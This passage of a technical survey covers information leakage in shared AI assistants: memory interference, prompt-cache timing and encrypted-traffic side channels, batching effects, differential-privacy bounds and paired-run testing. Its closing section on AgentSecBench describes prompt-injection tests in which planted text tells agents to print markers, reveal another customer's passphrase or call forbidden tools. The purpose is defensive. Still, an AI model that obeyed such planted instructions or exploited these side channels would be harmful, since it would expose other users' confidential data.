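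Ownership checks don't help if a team shares its agent's memory on purpose. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how one user's reasonable preference can affect another user's results. In its example, a user asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, which the agent stores. Another user later asks for the same count without the explanation and gets 2, although the correct answer is 0.

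They wrote 34 such conventions, including rules for rounding costs and for which messages to count. Each test paired a convention with another user's related task, which the agent could do correctly without the convention in its memory. They ran the second user's task with and without the first user's conversation in the shared memory, with three trials per pair, and counted how often the result changed. All the agents used GPT-4o. One wrote code to query two hospital databases and kept past questions and solutions in its memory. Another worked in a simulated Slack workspace and could see everyone's earlier conversations.

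| Task | Results changed | With cleaned memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital database MIMIC-III | 59.6% | 41% |
| Hospital database eICU | 70.7% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | 57.4% | 6% |

For the last column, a language model rewrote each conversation to remove personal conventions before the agent stored it. If the model couldn't separate the conventions from the useful content, the agent stored nothing. This worked well for Slack, where the conventions existed only as text. In the hospital agent's memory, the conventions were also in the solution code, which the model didn't rewrite and the agent often copied. Conventions that shaped a whole procedure were the hardest to remove.

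Users may not notice the problem. In eICU without cleaning, 98% of the failures were wrong answers and only 2% were missing ones.

The comparison in this experiment tests noninterference, with one user's earlier conversation as the hidden data. The rates don't show how often this happens in an ordinary office, because Yang and colleagues chose conventions that could cause errors and matched them with related tasks. The cleaning has a narrower goal than noninterference. It keeps the request and any facts in it, so a note that Ana asked about the price of Halvorsen could remain in memory even after perfect cleaning.

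*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) keeps labels attached to what an agent remembers. For each request, a planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. When the plan has finished, the system stores each result with its label and a description of what the result represents. The model writes later plans from the descriptions alone. If a plan needs a stored value, it includes a step that retrieves the value with its original label. Before the plan runs, a checker follows the labels through it, including both branches of every condition, and rejects the plan if a tool would receive data its policy doesn't allow. The folder summary that Ana requested on Monday therefore still has the folder's label on Tuesday, and the assistant can't email it to Ben.

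Girrens and Wang tested SPA on 97 tasks, each split into several requests. Agents completed 62.5% of the tasks without label checks and 35.3% with them. Most of the loss came from rules against using untrusted data in important actions, not from rules about secrecy. The checks had a smaller effect on the reuse of stored results. When a later request needed a result that an earlier one had stored, its plan retrieved that result in 95.4% of cases without the checks and 89.9% with them.

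SPA's design assumes one trusted user. An assistant shared by Ana and Ben would need labels on the descriptions too, since the planning model reads these along with records of earlier requests. A description such as "Summary of the Halvorsen acquisition folder" would reveal the acquisition to Ben even if he couldn't read the summary. When planning for Ben, the model should therefore see only the descriptions and records that he may read.

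### Caches

Before a model can write the first token of a reply, it has to process the whole context. For each token, it computes intermediate results that depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with the same text, the server can save the results for that text from the first request and reuse them for the second. This is called *prompt caching*. In principle it leaves the content of the second reply unchanged, but the reply starts sooner because there is less to compute.

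Suppose Ana asks the assistant about a long contract, and Ben then sends a request that begins with the same contract. If their requests share a cache, the reply to Ben may start unusually quickly, and he can infer from the speed that somebody else has been working on the contract.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. The researchers compared how quickly replies started for requests that began with the same text as an earlier request and for requests that didn't. They detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of these, one customer's request could speed up a request from an unrelated customer. They informed the providers, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organizations or updating their documentation. Before the results came out, OpenAI fixed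 the problem, which affected one of its embedding models (models that turn text into lists of numbers).

The leak Gu and colleagues found mostly lets an observer confirm a guess about what another user sent. The guessed text must be long, because detection fell to chance for short prompts. They couldn't recover unknown prompts token by token in practice, although they think it may be easier when most of the prompt is a known template.

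Gu and colleagues found that the OpenAI and Anthropic chat models they tested shared caches only within an organization, as the documentation said. This protects Ana and Ben's company from its competitors, but it doesn't protect Ana from Ben. Gu and colleagues suggest that a company like this could register different groups of employees as separate organizations.

A separate cache for each user removes the dependence completely. Gu and colleagues expect it to keep much of the speed advantage, because different users rarely send long texts with the same beginning. A company assistant is a partial exception, since every request may begin with the same standing instructions. The company can share the cached results for these instructions if it keeps them permanently. If they expired when nobody used the assistant, Ben could infer from a slow reply that his colleagues had been inactive. A provider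 can also delay replies that use the cache until they are as slow as the others. Users then lose the speed, but the provider still saves computation.

Separation by organization also depends on whose account sends the request. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) investigates this for OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many model providers. If a gateway uses one shared account for all its customers, a provider may treat them as a single organization and let them share a cache.

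Users can sometimes detect caching without measuring time. DeepSeek's service reports how many tokens of a request came from the cache. Gu and colleagues used this number to confirm that DeepSeek keeps a separate cache for each user. If users shared the cache, Ben could learn from the same number that someone had sent the text before him.

Caching can also slightly change a model's output. When Gu and colleagues sent the same text repeatedly to OpenAI's model, the numbers it returned differed by about 0.0001 or less between replies that seemed to use the cache and those that didn't. They suspect the cache stores results with fewer digits.

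### Batching

Rounding can also make Ben's replies depend on requests that have nothing in common with his. Servers process several users' requests together in a *batch* to use the hardware more efficiently. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how the server splits up long sums. This changes the order of addition, which can change the total because computers round intermediate results.

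Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and calculates the score for the token "freeze" as 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1004 back to 1000 at every step and ends with 1000. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 16, and then rounds 1016 to 1020. If the score for "hire" is 1010, an assistant at temperature zero recommends new hires with the first order and a freeze with the second. Real computers keep more digits, so two scores have to be very close for the order to change which token is chosen. But a long reply gives this many chances to happen, and one different token can change everything after it.

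Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that identical requests get different replies mainly because the load on the server changes, which changes the batch size. According to Willison (2025), who quotes the company's post, a common explanation had been that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. The batch-size effect occurs on ordinary processors as well as graphics chips.

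Strictly speaking, this is interference. The number of requests Ana sends is hidden from Ben. If it changes the size of his batch, and the batch size changes his draft, then his view depends on hidden data, even though nothing Ana wrote entered the calculation. At temperature zero, the total variation distance could reach 1 if one draft always appeared when the deal team was busy and another when it wasn't. In practice, it should be much lower because many other people's requests also affect the batch size. Processing never increases the distance, so Ben can't learn more about Ana's activity from this kind of rounding than he could from the batch sizes themselves.

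Sampling at a normal temperature also weakens the effect, as an original calculation shows. Suppose rounding changes every token's score by at most δ. In the worst case, it raises the scores of some set of tokens by δ and lowers all the others by δ, which multiplies the odds of drawing from that set by exp(2δ/T) at temperature T. The probability of the set then changes by at most

tanh(δ / 2T) ≤ δ / (2T).

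If δ is 0.001 and T is 1, the distance for one token is at most 0.0005. The earlier formula for conversations then gives a distance of at most about 0.095 for a 200-token reply. The bound becomes useless as T approaches zero, because a tiny change in a score can then move nearly all the probability from one token to another.

To remove the dependence, Thinking Machines Lab published *batch-invariant* versions of the main operations, which give each request the same result whatever the batch size. LMSYS built on these in SGLang, its software for running models. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) cites 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs with ordinary operations. With batch-invariant operations, all the outputs matched, with an overhead of about 34%. Morph sells a code-editing model, and its figures are only a rough guide to the overhead on other systems.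 Batch-invariant operations don't stop Ana's requests from slowing Ben's down.

In some models, the content of other people's requests can also affect a user's output. A *mixture-of-experts* model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Some implementations limit how many tokens each expert can process in one batch. Suppose an expert has room for 100 tokens, Ana's contract takes 95 places, and ten of Ben's tokens would normally go to the same expert. Only five fit, and the other five skip that expert or go to a different one. If Ana had sent a different text of the same length, more of its tokens might have gone to other experts, leaving enough room for Ben's.

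Batch-invariant addition can't fix this, because the model does different calculations for Ben's tokens, not just the same ones with different rounding. The server would have to reserve places for each request or give every expert enough room for all the tokens in the batch. Either option can use more memory or leave capacity idle.

### Encrypted traffic

Some observers can also see signs of other people's conversations. Carl, who works in IT, may be able to monitor the office network. The assistant encrypts its replies but normally sends them in small pieces as the model writes them. Encryption hides the text in each piece, but not its size or when it arrives.

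In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) at Microsoft tested whether the sizes and timing of encrypted messages are enough to recognize the topic of a conversation. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to recognize the topic from those two signals alone. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models and 71.2% for the least affected model, where 100% is a perfect score.

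They also estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic, an observer could pick out a fifth of the relevant conversations with no false alarms for those 17 models. This estimate is less certain than the test scores because they extrapolated it from much smaller samples, and real traffic is more varied. But the tests covered only single questions, and a longer conversation might give an observer more information.

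McDonald and Bar Or tested three partial remedies. Adding random text to each piece lowered the attack's score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8% for GPT-4o mini, and helped more with most of the other models. Adding fake messages lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 98.1% to 93.3%, but typically doubles or triples the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random text to their replies. McDonald and Bar Or think this probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, but better classifiers could change that.

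A stronger remedy is to send pieces of the same size at a constant rate. If every reply also has the same total length, neither size nor timing depends on the text. For example, the assistant could pad every reply to 1,000 tokens, but a 200-token answer would then use five times the bandwidth. It would also have to cut off longer answers and send slowly enough that the server always has the next piece ready.

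### Which effects belong to the view?

What an observer can see determines which shared components matter:

| What the observer can see | Components that can cause interference |
|---|---|
| The text of their own replies | Weights, memory, batch rounding, limited expert capacity |
| Response times as well | Also caches and the load on the server |
| Network traffic as well | Also the size and timing of other people's encrypted messages |

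Published definitions differ in which observations they cover. Tiwari and colleagues cover the distribution of outputs and when a reply ends, but not how quickly it arrives. Girrens and Wang exclude side channels in the components their system relies on. Gu and colleagues look only at response times, and their "no caching" hypothesis amounts to noninterference for an observer who sees only those times.

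A good practical reason to leave out timing is that almost any request on a shared server can slightly delay another, so a definition that includes exact times would reject nearly every affordable system. But Ben's view has to include whatever the interface lets him measure, even delays too small for people to notice, because he may use the assistant through a program that records times to the millisecond, or write a script that does.

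A company can limit what Ben learns from response times. For example, the mediator could hold every reply until exactly ten seconds after the request. If all replies are ready by then, Ben learns nothing from their timing. If 1% of them are late when the deal team is busy and none are late otherwise, timing contributes a distance of 0.01. But everyone then has to wait ten seconds, even for a one-word answer, and nobody can watch a reply appear as the model writes it.

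Batching can affect a user's output even when timing is excluded, because rounding can vary with the batch and change the text. A company that promises exactly equal output distributions therefore has to use batch-invariant operations or keep requests with different permissions in separate batches. Otherwise, it can promise only that the distributions are close.

A bank with an active deal may want to give the deal team a separate copy of the model on separate servers. The traders' replies then can't depend on the deal team's requests through caches, batches, expert capacity or server load. The bank pays for hardware that sits idle when the deal team isn't using it, and it still has to keep the deal out of the memory and weights that the traders' model uses.

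## How can remaining dependence be bounded and tested?

Removing every dependence can cost more than a company wants to pay, as the deal team's separate servers show. The company may then accept a small effect of hidden data on Ben's view, as long as it can set a limit and check it. *Approximate noninterference* states the limit as a number δ between 0 and 1. Let Y be Ben's view of a whole run. For every v, every way Ben might choose his questions, and any h and h′ that could occur with v,

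TV(P(Y | v, h), P(Y | v, h′)) ≤ δ.

If δ is 0, this is probabilistic noninterference. Li and colleagues use a criterion of the same form to decide when an agent's skills need runtime checks. If δ is 0.01, someone who initially considers h and h′ equally likely can guess correctly at most 50.5% of the time.

### Three ways to limit a leak

A small distance can still allow a rare but disastrous leak. Suppose the folder holds an access key of 256 random bits, and the assistant pastes the key into 1% of Ben's drafts and ignores it in the rest. The distance between the distributions of drafts for any two keys is only 0.01, but Ben learns the whole key from any draft that contains it.

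*Differential privacy* is a stricter limit that researchers developed for publishing statistics about people. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, give the standard definition. In the notation used here, it requires

P(Y ∈ E | h) ≤ e^ε · P(Y ∈ E | h′) + δ

for every set of views E and every pair of neighbouring datasets h and h′. If δ is 0, no view can multiply anyone's odds between h and h′ by more than e^ε, whatever they believed beforehand. The leaky assistant has ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, because a freeze is three times as likely with an acquisition as without one. The assistant that pastes the key has no finite ε when δ is 0, because the pasted key has probability 0.01 if it is the real one and 0 otherwise.

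If ε is 0 instead, no event's probability may differ by more than δ, which is the limit on total variation again. The remaining difference is in which datasets we compare. Neighbouring datasets usually differ in one record, so the guarantee protects each person's record separately, whereas noninterference compares all states of the hidden data. With δ = 0, changing k records can multiply an event's probability by up to e^(kε), so a limit that protects one employee's salary may do little to protect a department's total.

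*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which an observation reduces uncertainty about a secret. Alpay and Alpay define confidentiality leakage as the mutual information between the secret and the response, given everything the policy permits the user to learn. This average depends on what the observer believed beforehand. A draft from the leaky assistant gives Ben an average of 0.12 bits if he initially thinks an acquisition is 50% likely, but 0.05 bits if he thinks it is 10% likely.

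| Measure | What it limits | Whom the limit covers | Leaky assistant | Assistant that pastes the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Change in the probability of any event | Anyone comparing two states, on average over views | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Differential privacy, δ = 0 | Change in the odds after any view | Every observer and every view | ε = 1.1 | no finite ε |
| Mutual information | Average information gained | Observers with one particular prior | 0.12 bits at even odds | 2.56 bits |

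A company that mainly worries about slight shifts in Ben's drafts can use total variation. If a single disclosure would be a disaster, the company should use differential privacy with δ at or near 0.

### How small leaks add up

The limit has to cover the whole conversation, because small distances accumulate. By the earlier formula, 100 independent replies with a distance of at most 0.01 each have a total distance of at most

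1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The assistant that pastes the key reaches this limit, since it has a 0.63 probability of pasting the key at least once in 100 drafts. Other assistants stay well below it. Suppose an assistant recommends a freeze with probability 0.51 if the company plans an acquisition and 0.50 if it doesn't. Each draft again has a distance of 0.01, but the total for 100 drafts is only about 0.08, because one extra freeze in a hundred is small compared with the random variation in the number of freezes.

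If the company knows only the limit for each reply, it has to assume the worse case. To keep the total below 0.05 over 100 replies, it has to limit the distance to about 0.0005 per reply.

The other two measures add up across replies. A hundred replies with ε = 0.01 each can multiply the odds by up to e¹, or about 2.7. For independent replies, the total mutual information is at most the sum of the individual amounts, and it can never exceed Ben's initial uncertainty.

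### A limit from the sampling temperature

As the calculation for rounding errors showed, sampling limits how much a small change in a token's score can change its probability. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses this limit to calculate ε for a whole reply. It assumes that replacing one record in the data changes every token's score by at most Δ, whatever the model has written so far.

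Recall that at temperature T, the model draws a token with score zᵢ with probability exp(zᵢ / T) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all tokens j. If no score changes by more than Δ, the top of this fraction changes by a factor of at most exp(Δ / T). Z is a sum of terms that each change by at most that factor, so Z does too. In the worst case the top rises while Z falls, which multiplies the probability of the token by

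exp(2Δ / T).

Multiplying over the L tokens of a reply, its probability can change by a factor of at most exp(2ΔL / T), so

ε ≤ 2ΔL / T.

Suppose one record changes the scores by at most 0.1, the reply has 500 tokens, and the temperature is 1. Then the limit, ε, is 2 × 0.1 × 500 / 1 = 100. This allows Ben's odds to change by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, which is too large to offer any useful protection. The company could reduce ε to 1 by raising the temperature to 100, but a token with a score 10 points above another's would then be only 1.1 times as likely, and the reply would be close to a random string. To reach the same ε at temperature 1, one record could change the scores by at most 0.001.

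The bound doesn't prove that such a reply leaks, because it adds up the worst case for every token. In an ordinary draft, most tokens may hardly depend on the record, and the changes in their probabilities can cancel out. The bound also holds only if Δ is known, and Yang and Zhu assume a value without explaining how to establish one for a real agent. A record that contains an instruction could change some scores by much more than 0.1.

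Yang and Zhu also tested the effect of temperature on the small model GPT-2. They gave it a list of cybersecurity incidents and asked for the most frequent type of attack, then repeated the question with a neighbouring list. For replies of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, they sampled 250 responses at each of several temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0 and sorted them into a fixed set of labels. The estimated total variation distance between the responses to the two lists generally fell as the temperature rose.

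This doesn't happen for every prompt. In an earlier example, the assistant recommended a freeze with probability 0.9 or 0.6, depending on the folder. At temperature zero it would recommend a freeze in both cases, so raising the temperature to 1 increases the distance from 0 to 0.3.

DP-Prompt guarantees a value of Δ by forcing every score into a fixed range before sampling. According to Thareja and colleagues, a range of width b gives ε = 2bL / T, the same formula with b in place of Δ. They found that a width of 5 produced garbled text. With a width of 50 and a temperature of 0.75, the text was readable, but ε was above 100,000.

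### Blending two distributions

DP-Fusion, the method that Thareja and colleagues propose, limits the effect of particular pieces of text instead of every score. Someone, or a program called a tagger, first marks the sensitive words in a document and sorts them into groups, such as names and dates. The system then writes a paraphrase one token at a time:

1. It runs the model on the document with all sensitive words replaced by placeholders, which gives a public distribution for the next token.
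2. For each group, it runs the model again with only that group's words restored, which gives a private distribution.
3. It mixes each private distribution with the public one, using as much of the private one as a preset limit allows.
4. It averages the mixtures over all groups and draws the next token from the result.

The limit is on the *Rényi divergence* of order 2, a measure of how far apart two distributions are that gives extra weight to large ratios. For distributions P and Q it is

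log Σ P(y)² / Q(y),

and the system applies the limit in both directions. The divergence never falls as the private share grows, so a simple search finds the largest share that fits.

With a limit in place, Ben's draft may still draw on the folder, but only slightly. For our own calculation, we treat the recommendation as one token and the folder as the only group. Suppose the model recommends a freeze with probability 0.2 without the folder and 0.6 with it. Under a limit of 0.01, the private share can be about 10%, and the mixture recommends a freeze with probability 0.24. Under a limit of 0.10, the share can be about 32%, and the probability is 0.33.

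The limits for individual tokens add up over the text. Thareja and colleagues report an ε of 16 for the whole paraphrase at the strictest setting they tested and 66 at the loosest, both with δ = 0.001. An ε of 16 still allows the odds to change by a factor of almost nine million. Their formula also adds ln(1/δ), so with this δ, ε can't fall below about 6.9, however strict the limit for each token is.

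The measured leakage was much lower than these numbers allow. The tests used Qwen 2.5 7B and European Court of Human Rights cases in which people had marked the private details by hand. The attacker knew the model and the method, and saw the whole document except the group of words it was trying to identify. It had to pick those words from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Perplexity here measures how well the original document fits the model's predictions, and the best possible score is 1.

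| Method | Perplexity | Success of five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the full document | 1.03 | 46–63% |
| Paraphrase with sensitive words removed | 1.46 | 27–29% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.01 | 1.459 | 26–27% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.10 | 1.426 | 29% |
| DP-Prompt, width 50, temperature 1.75 | 8.44 | 16–29% |

DP-Fusion produces far better text than DP-Prompt at a similar level of measured privacy. But it does barely better than removing the sensitive words, which is simpler and leaves no dependence on them. The attackers' success above 20% after removal must come from clues in the visible text, the choice of candidates, or chance. Thareja and colleagues attribute DP-Fusion's small advantage over removal to these documents containing few private words, which leaves little for blending to preserve. They report a larger advantage on medical documents.

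The guarantee covers only the words that the tagger marks, and one off-the-shelf tagger missed 3.9% of the private details in the court cases. Almost any sentence in the acquisition folder could hint at the deal, so the company would have to mark the whole folder. The guarantee also limits only how much the output changes when a group is included rather than left out. Replacing one version of the group with another can change the output by more than that limit. The system needs one model run for each group and one more for the public version, although these can run in parallel.

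### Budgets for a whole task

A company may also want to limit how much an agent reveals over a long task with many recipients. *OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) describes a mediator that assigns a score to each disclosure and stops the agent from exceeding a fixed total.

Leakage is measured in bits of *min-entropy*, which measures how hard a secret is to guess in one attempt. If an observer's best guess was right with probability p before a message and q after it, the message leaked log₂(q / p) bits. When the leaky assistant's freeze raises Ben's confidence from 0.5 to 0.75, it leaks 0.58 bits. In their comparisons, Xie and Li use a budget of 4 bits, which lets the probability of a correct guess grow by a factor of 16. This budget is strict for a secret with a million equally likely values, but it doesn't protect the answer to whether the company plans an acquisition, because going from even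 odds to certainty takes only 1 bit.

Before a message leaves, a small language model called the *defender* marks the sensitive parts and proposes whether to keep each one, redact it, make it less specific, replace it with a template, or drop it. A program without a language model then checks the proposal against written rules and looks up the penalty for each action in a table. It multiplies the penalty by 1, 2 or 4, depending on how much the company trusts the recipient, and adds the result to a running total. If the total would exceed a set limit, the system tries stronger edits. If none of these works, it refuses or asks the user.

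In Xie and Li's example, an agent buys a plane ticket. The airline needs the passenger's name and date of birth, which have illustrative values of 1.2 and 1.4 bits, so the purchase uses 2.6 bits of a 4-bit budget. The earlier search for flights requires neither and uses none of the budget.

Xie and Li prove that the total estimated leakage never exceeds the budget, even if an attacker takes control of the defender, because the program refuses any message that would take the total over. Their claim that the estimates are at least as large as the real leaks is empirical. To set the estimates, they had other language models guess secrets from edited messages, and took a cautious upper estimate of how much the messages helped. The estimates were at least as large as the measured leak in 96.6% of cases with those models, but in 92.1% when stronger models did the guessing. Adding a safety margin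 and a further check raised this to 95.3%. Attackers will keep getting better models, so the company would have to repeat the measurement.

On Xie and Li's own benchmark of 500 tasks, OCELOT leaked less and completed more tasks than the other defences:

| System | Average leak | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| OCELOT | 0.31 bits | 91.3% |
| OCELOT with fixed rules as the defender | 1.07 bits | 81.9% |
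| CaMeL | 0.52 bits | 62.3% |
| RTBAS | 1.18 bits | 80.5% |
| PrivacyChecker, a filter for single messages | 1.97 bits | 86.1% |

OCELOT also did best on four benchmarks from other researchers. In tasks of up to 50 steps, its leakage levelled off near 1 bit, while leakage from filters that judge one message at a time exceeded 4 bits after 18 to 24 steps. On 200 tasks that people had written and labelled independently of OCELOT's rules, it leaked 0.61 bits and completed 85.4%. Four recipients who pooled what they had received recovered the secret in 6.8% of cases, and eight recovered it in 11.9%. The measured leaks leave out disclosures to recipients the task requires, such as the airline, so they understate how much information leaves the user's computer.

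OCELOT wouldn't necessarily limit the leak in Ben's draft. It counts the sensitive parts of a message against a budget, and a recommendation to freeze hiring may not contain any. Unless the defender recognizes that the recommendation could reveal the acquisition, the draft could use none of the budget. OCELOT's refusals can also reveal information, as with the filters discussed earlier. And each budget covers one task, so someone who can start many tasks may learn more than any single budget allows.

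### Testing with paired runs

A company can test the finished system from outside, whichever limit it sets. The tester picks a request and two versions of the folder, then runs the whole system many times with each version. The runs must start before the assistant writes any notes about the folder, for the reason given earlier. The tester should also run the two versions in random order, so that a busy server or a software update affects both equally.

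The tester then reduces each view to a *statistic*, such as whether the draft recommends a freeze, and compares the two groups with a *two-sample test*. This estimates how often a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance if the folder had no effect. Suppose 30 of 50 drafts recommend a freeze with an acquisition planned and 10 of 50 without one. The tester can pool the 100 drafts and shuffle them into two new groups of 50. A gap this large would appear about once in 12,000 shuffles.

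The prompt cache audit described earlier was a test of this kind, with response time as the statistic. For whole texts, the tester can train a classifier on half the drafts to guess which version of the folder each draft came from, then score it on the other half. If the two versions are equally common and the classifier is right for 70% of the unseen drafts, the estimated distance is at least 0.4.

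The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. In the simplest case, the tester knows that the assistant recommends a freeze 60% of the time with one version and 20% with the other, and wants to tell which version is in use. A natural rule is to put the threshold halfway, at 40%, and choose the first version if the share of freezes is above it. *Hoeffding's bound*, a standard result in probability, limits how often this goes wrong. The average of n independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most

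exp(−2nt²),

and the same holds for falling short of it. Here t is 0.2, the distance from either rate to the threshold. With 50 drafts the chance of error is at most exp(−4), which is below 2%.

If the rates are 0.50 and 0.51, t is 0.005. To keep the error at most 5%, we need exp(−2n × 0.005²) ≤ 0.05, so n must be about 60,000. Hoeffding's bound is conservative, and a more exact calculation gives about 27,000, still a lot of drafts for one request and one statistic. If the gap between the rates is half as large, the number of runs needed quadruples.

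The tester knows neither rate and has to estimate the gap. Alpay and Alpay give a version of Hoeffding's bound for this case. With n independent pairs of runs, the estimated gap is wrong by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−nt²/2). For 95% confidence, the tester needs about 740 pairs to estimate the gap to within 0.1, and about 74,000 to estimate it to within 0.01.

A company that can read its model's token probabilities can measure the distance for a complete reply more cheaply, as an original derivation shows. Let P and Q be the distributions of the reply under the two versions of the folder. Their distance is the average of

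max(0, 1 − Q(y) / P(y))

over replies y drawn from P. The company samples a draft with the first version and multiplies its token probabilities to get P(y). It then feeds the same draft to the model with the second version to get Q(y). Each value lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's bound about 740 drafts give the distance to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however long the drafts are. This works for a single reply that reaches Ben unchanged. If the agent also uses tools or its memory, the company has to know the probabilities of those steps too.

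### What a test can establish

A test that finds a difference can be strong evidence that the system lacks noninterference, since a single exception breaks the property. Li and colleagues point out that a finite sample can never prove that two distributions differ, but with more runs the tester can make a false alarm as unlikely as she wants. She also has to account for how many comparisons she makes. If she tries 100 unrelated statistics and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, about five will show a difference even if the system satisfies noninterference. She can handle this by choosing the statistic in advance, or by retesting any surprising result with new runs.

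A test that finds no difference supports a claim about only the requests, secrets and statistic that the tester tried. For example, a fixed script would almost never trigger the earlier leak that depended on quoting a random reference number. The tester could also miss a dependence by comparing two acquisition prices when the draft depends only on whether there is an acquisition, or by counting freezes when the folder affects how often the draft recommends delaying a lease.

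Even for the case she tried, the test gives only a range of possible gaps. If 25 of 50 drafts recommend a freeze with each version of the folder, the estimated gap is zero, but a real gap of 0.15 could easily produce the same numbers. The tester should report the largest gap that the data don't rule out, not just that the system passed. She should also test again when the company changes the model, its instructions or its tools, because any of these can change the distributions.

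### AgentSecBench

AgentSecBench, the set of tests by Alpay and Alpay, applies paired runs to agents. Its definition of security allows approved releases. Let O be the material that reaches the agent from outside, including anything an attacker planted, and let O₀ be a harmless version. L is the function of this material that the policy permits the agent to use, and Bad is a forbidden event. The agent is secure up to ε if

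|P(Bad | O) − P(Bad | O₀)| ≤ ε whenever L(O) = L(O₀).

L has the same role here as the released function D had earlier. The condition covers only the event Bad, whereas total variation covers every event in the view. An agent can therefore meet the condition with ε = 0 and still reveal the secret in a way that doesn't count as Bad.

In the experiments, a response is Bad if it contains a planted marker. There are three kinds of test. In the first, a document to be summarized ends with an instruction to print a marker. In the second, the context includes another customer's record with a secret passphrase and a request to reveal it. In the third, a tool's output contains an instruction for the agent to use a forbidden tool. Each kind has eight cases, and every case has a harmless counterpart without the marker. Alpay and Alpay ran all of them on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, for a total of 576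 runs.

They compared six conditions. One had no defence. *Delimiters* put marks around the untrusted text and told the model to treat it as data. A *filter* replaced lines that looked like commands or named a forbidden tool. *Provenance gating* removed other customers' secrets, *least privilege* removed the names of forbidden tools, and the last condition combined these measures. For each run, Alpay and Alpay recorded whether the marker was still in the context when the model began to write. The table gives the rate of violations for both models together, and whether the defence had removed the marker:

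| Defence | Obeys planted instruction | Reveals passphrase | Picks forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, visible | 18.8%, visible | 93.8%, visible |
| Delimiters | 6.2%, visible | 56.2%, visible | 68.8%, visible |
| Filter | 0%, removed in 62.5% | 12.5%, visible | 0%, removed |
| Provenance gating | 0%, visible | 0%, removed | 100%, visible |
| Least privilege | 0%, visible | 18.8%, visible | 0%, removed |
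| Combined | 0%, removed | 0%, removed | 0%, removed |

The models never produced a marker that the defence had removed, and no marker appeared in the harmless runs. This was almost inevitable, since a model can print a missing marker only by inventing it. The result therefore shows that the defences deleted the right strings, but it is little evidence about the models. When the marker stayed in the context, the outcome depended on the model and the task. The planted instruction had no effect even without a defence, so the zeros in that column aren't evidence that any of the defences work.

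Alpay and Alpay combine the two situations in a formula. If a defence leaves the secret visible with probability q, the overall risk is

q · p_open + (1 − q) · p_closed,

where p_open and p_closed are the probabilities of a violation with the secret visible and with it removed. A filter that misses one secret in ten, used with a model that reveals half the secrets it sees, gives a risk of 5% plus the small chance that the model invents a marker.

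Delimiters seem to have made the passphrase leak worse, with nine disclosures against three, but each percentage in the table comes from only 16 runs. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, and the cases may be too similar to count as independent. The zeros are also uncertain, because even if the 16 runs were independent, no violations would be compatible with a true rate of up to 17%.

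A search for markers misses paraphrases and advice that changes with the secret without stating it. A classifier that compares complete responses would detect more of these leaks, but it would need many more runs.

Both models are tiny by current standards. A larger model may be better at ignoring planted requests, but it may also be better at following them and at passing on a secret in different words. We therefore can't assume that the rates for visible markers apply to the assistants companies use today.

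The models also chose the most likely token every time, so each case produced one response instead of a distribution. The percentages are therefore the share of the eight cases that failed, not the probability of failure in any one case. A tester could use the same cases to test noninterference by giving the other customer one of two passphrases, sampling many complete responses with each, and checking whether a classifier can tell the two groups of responses apart.
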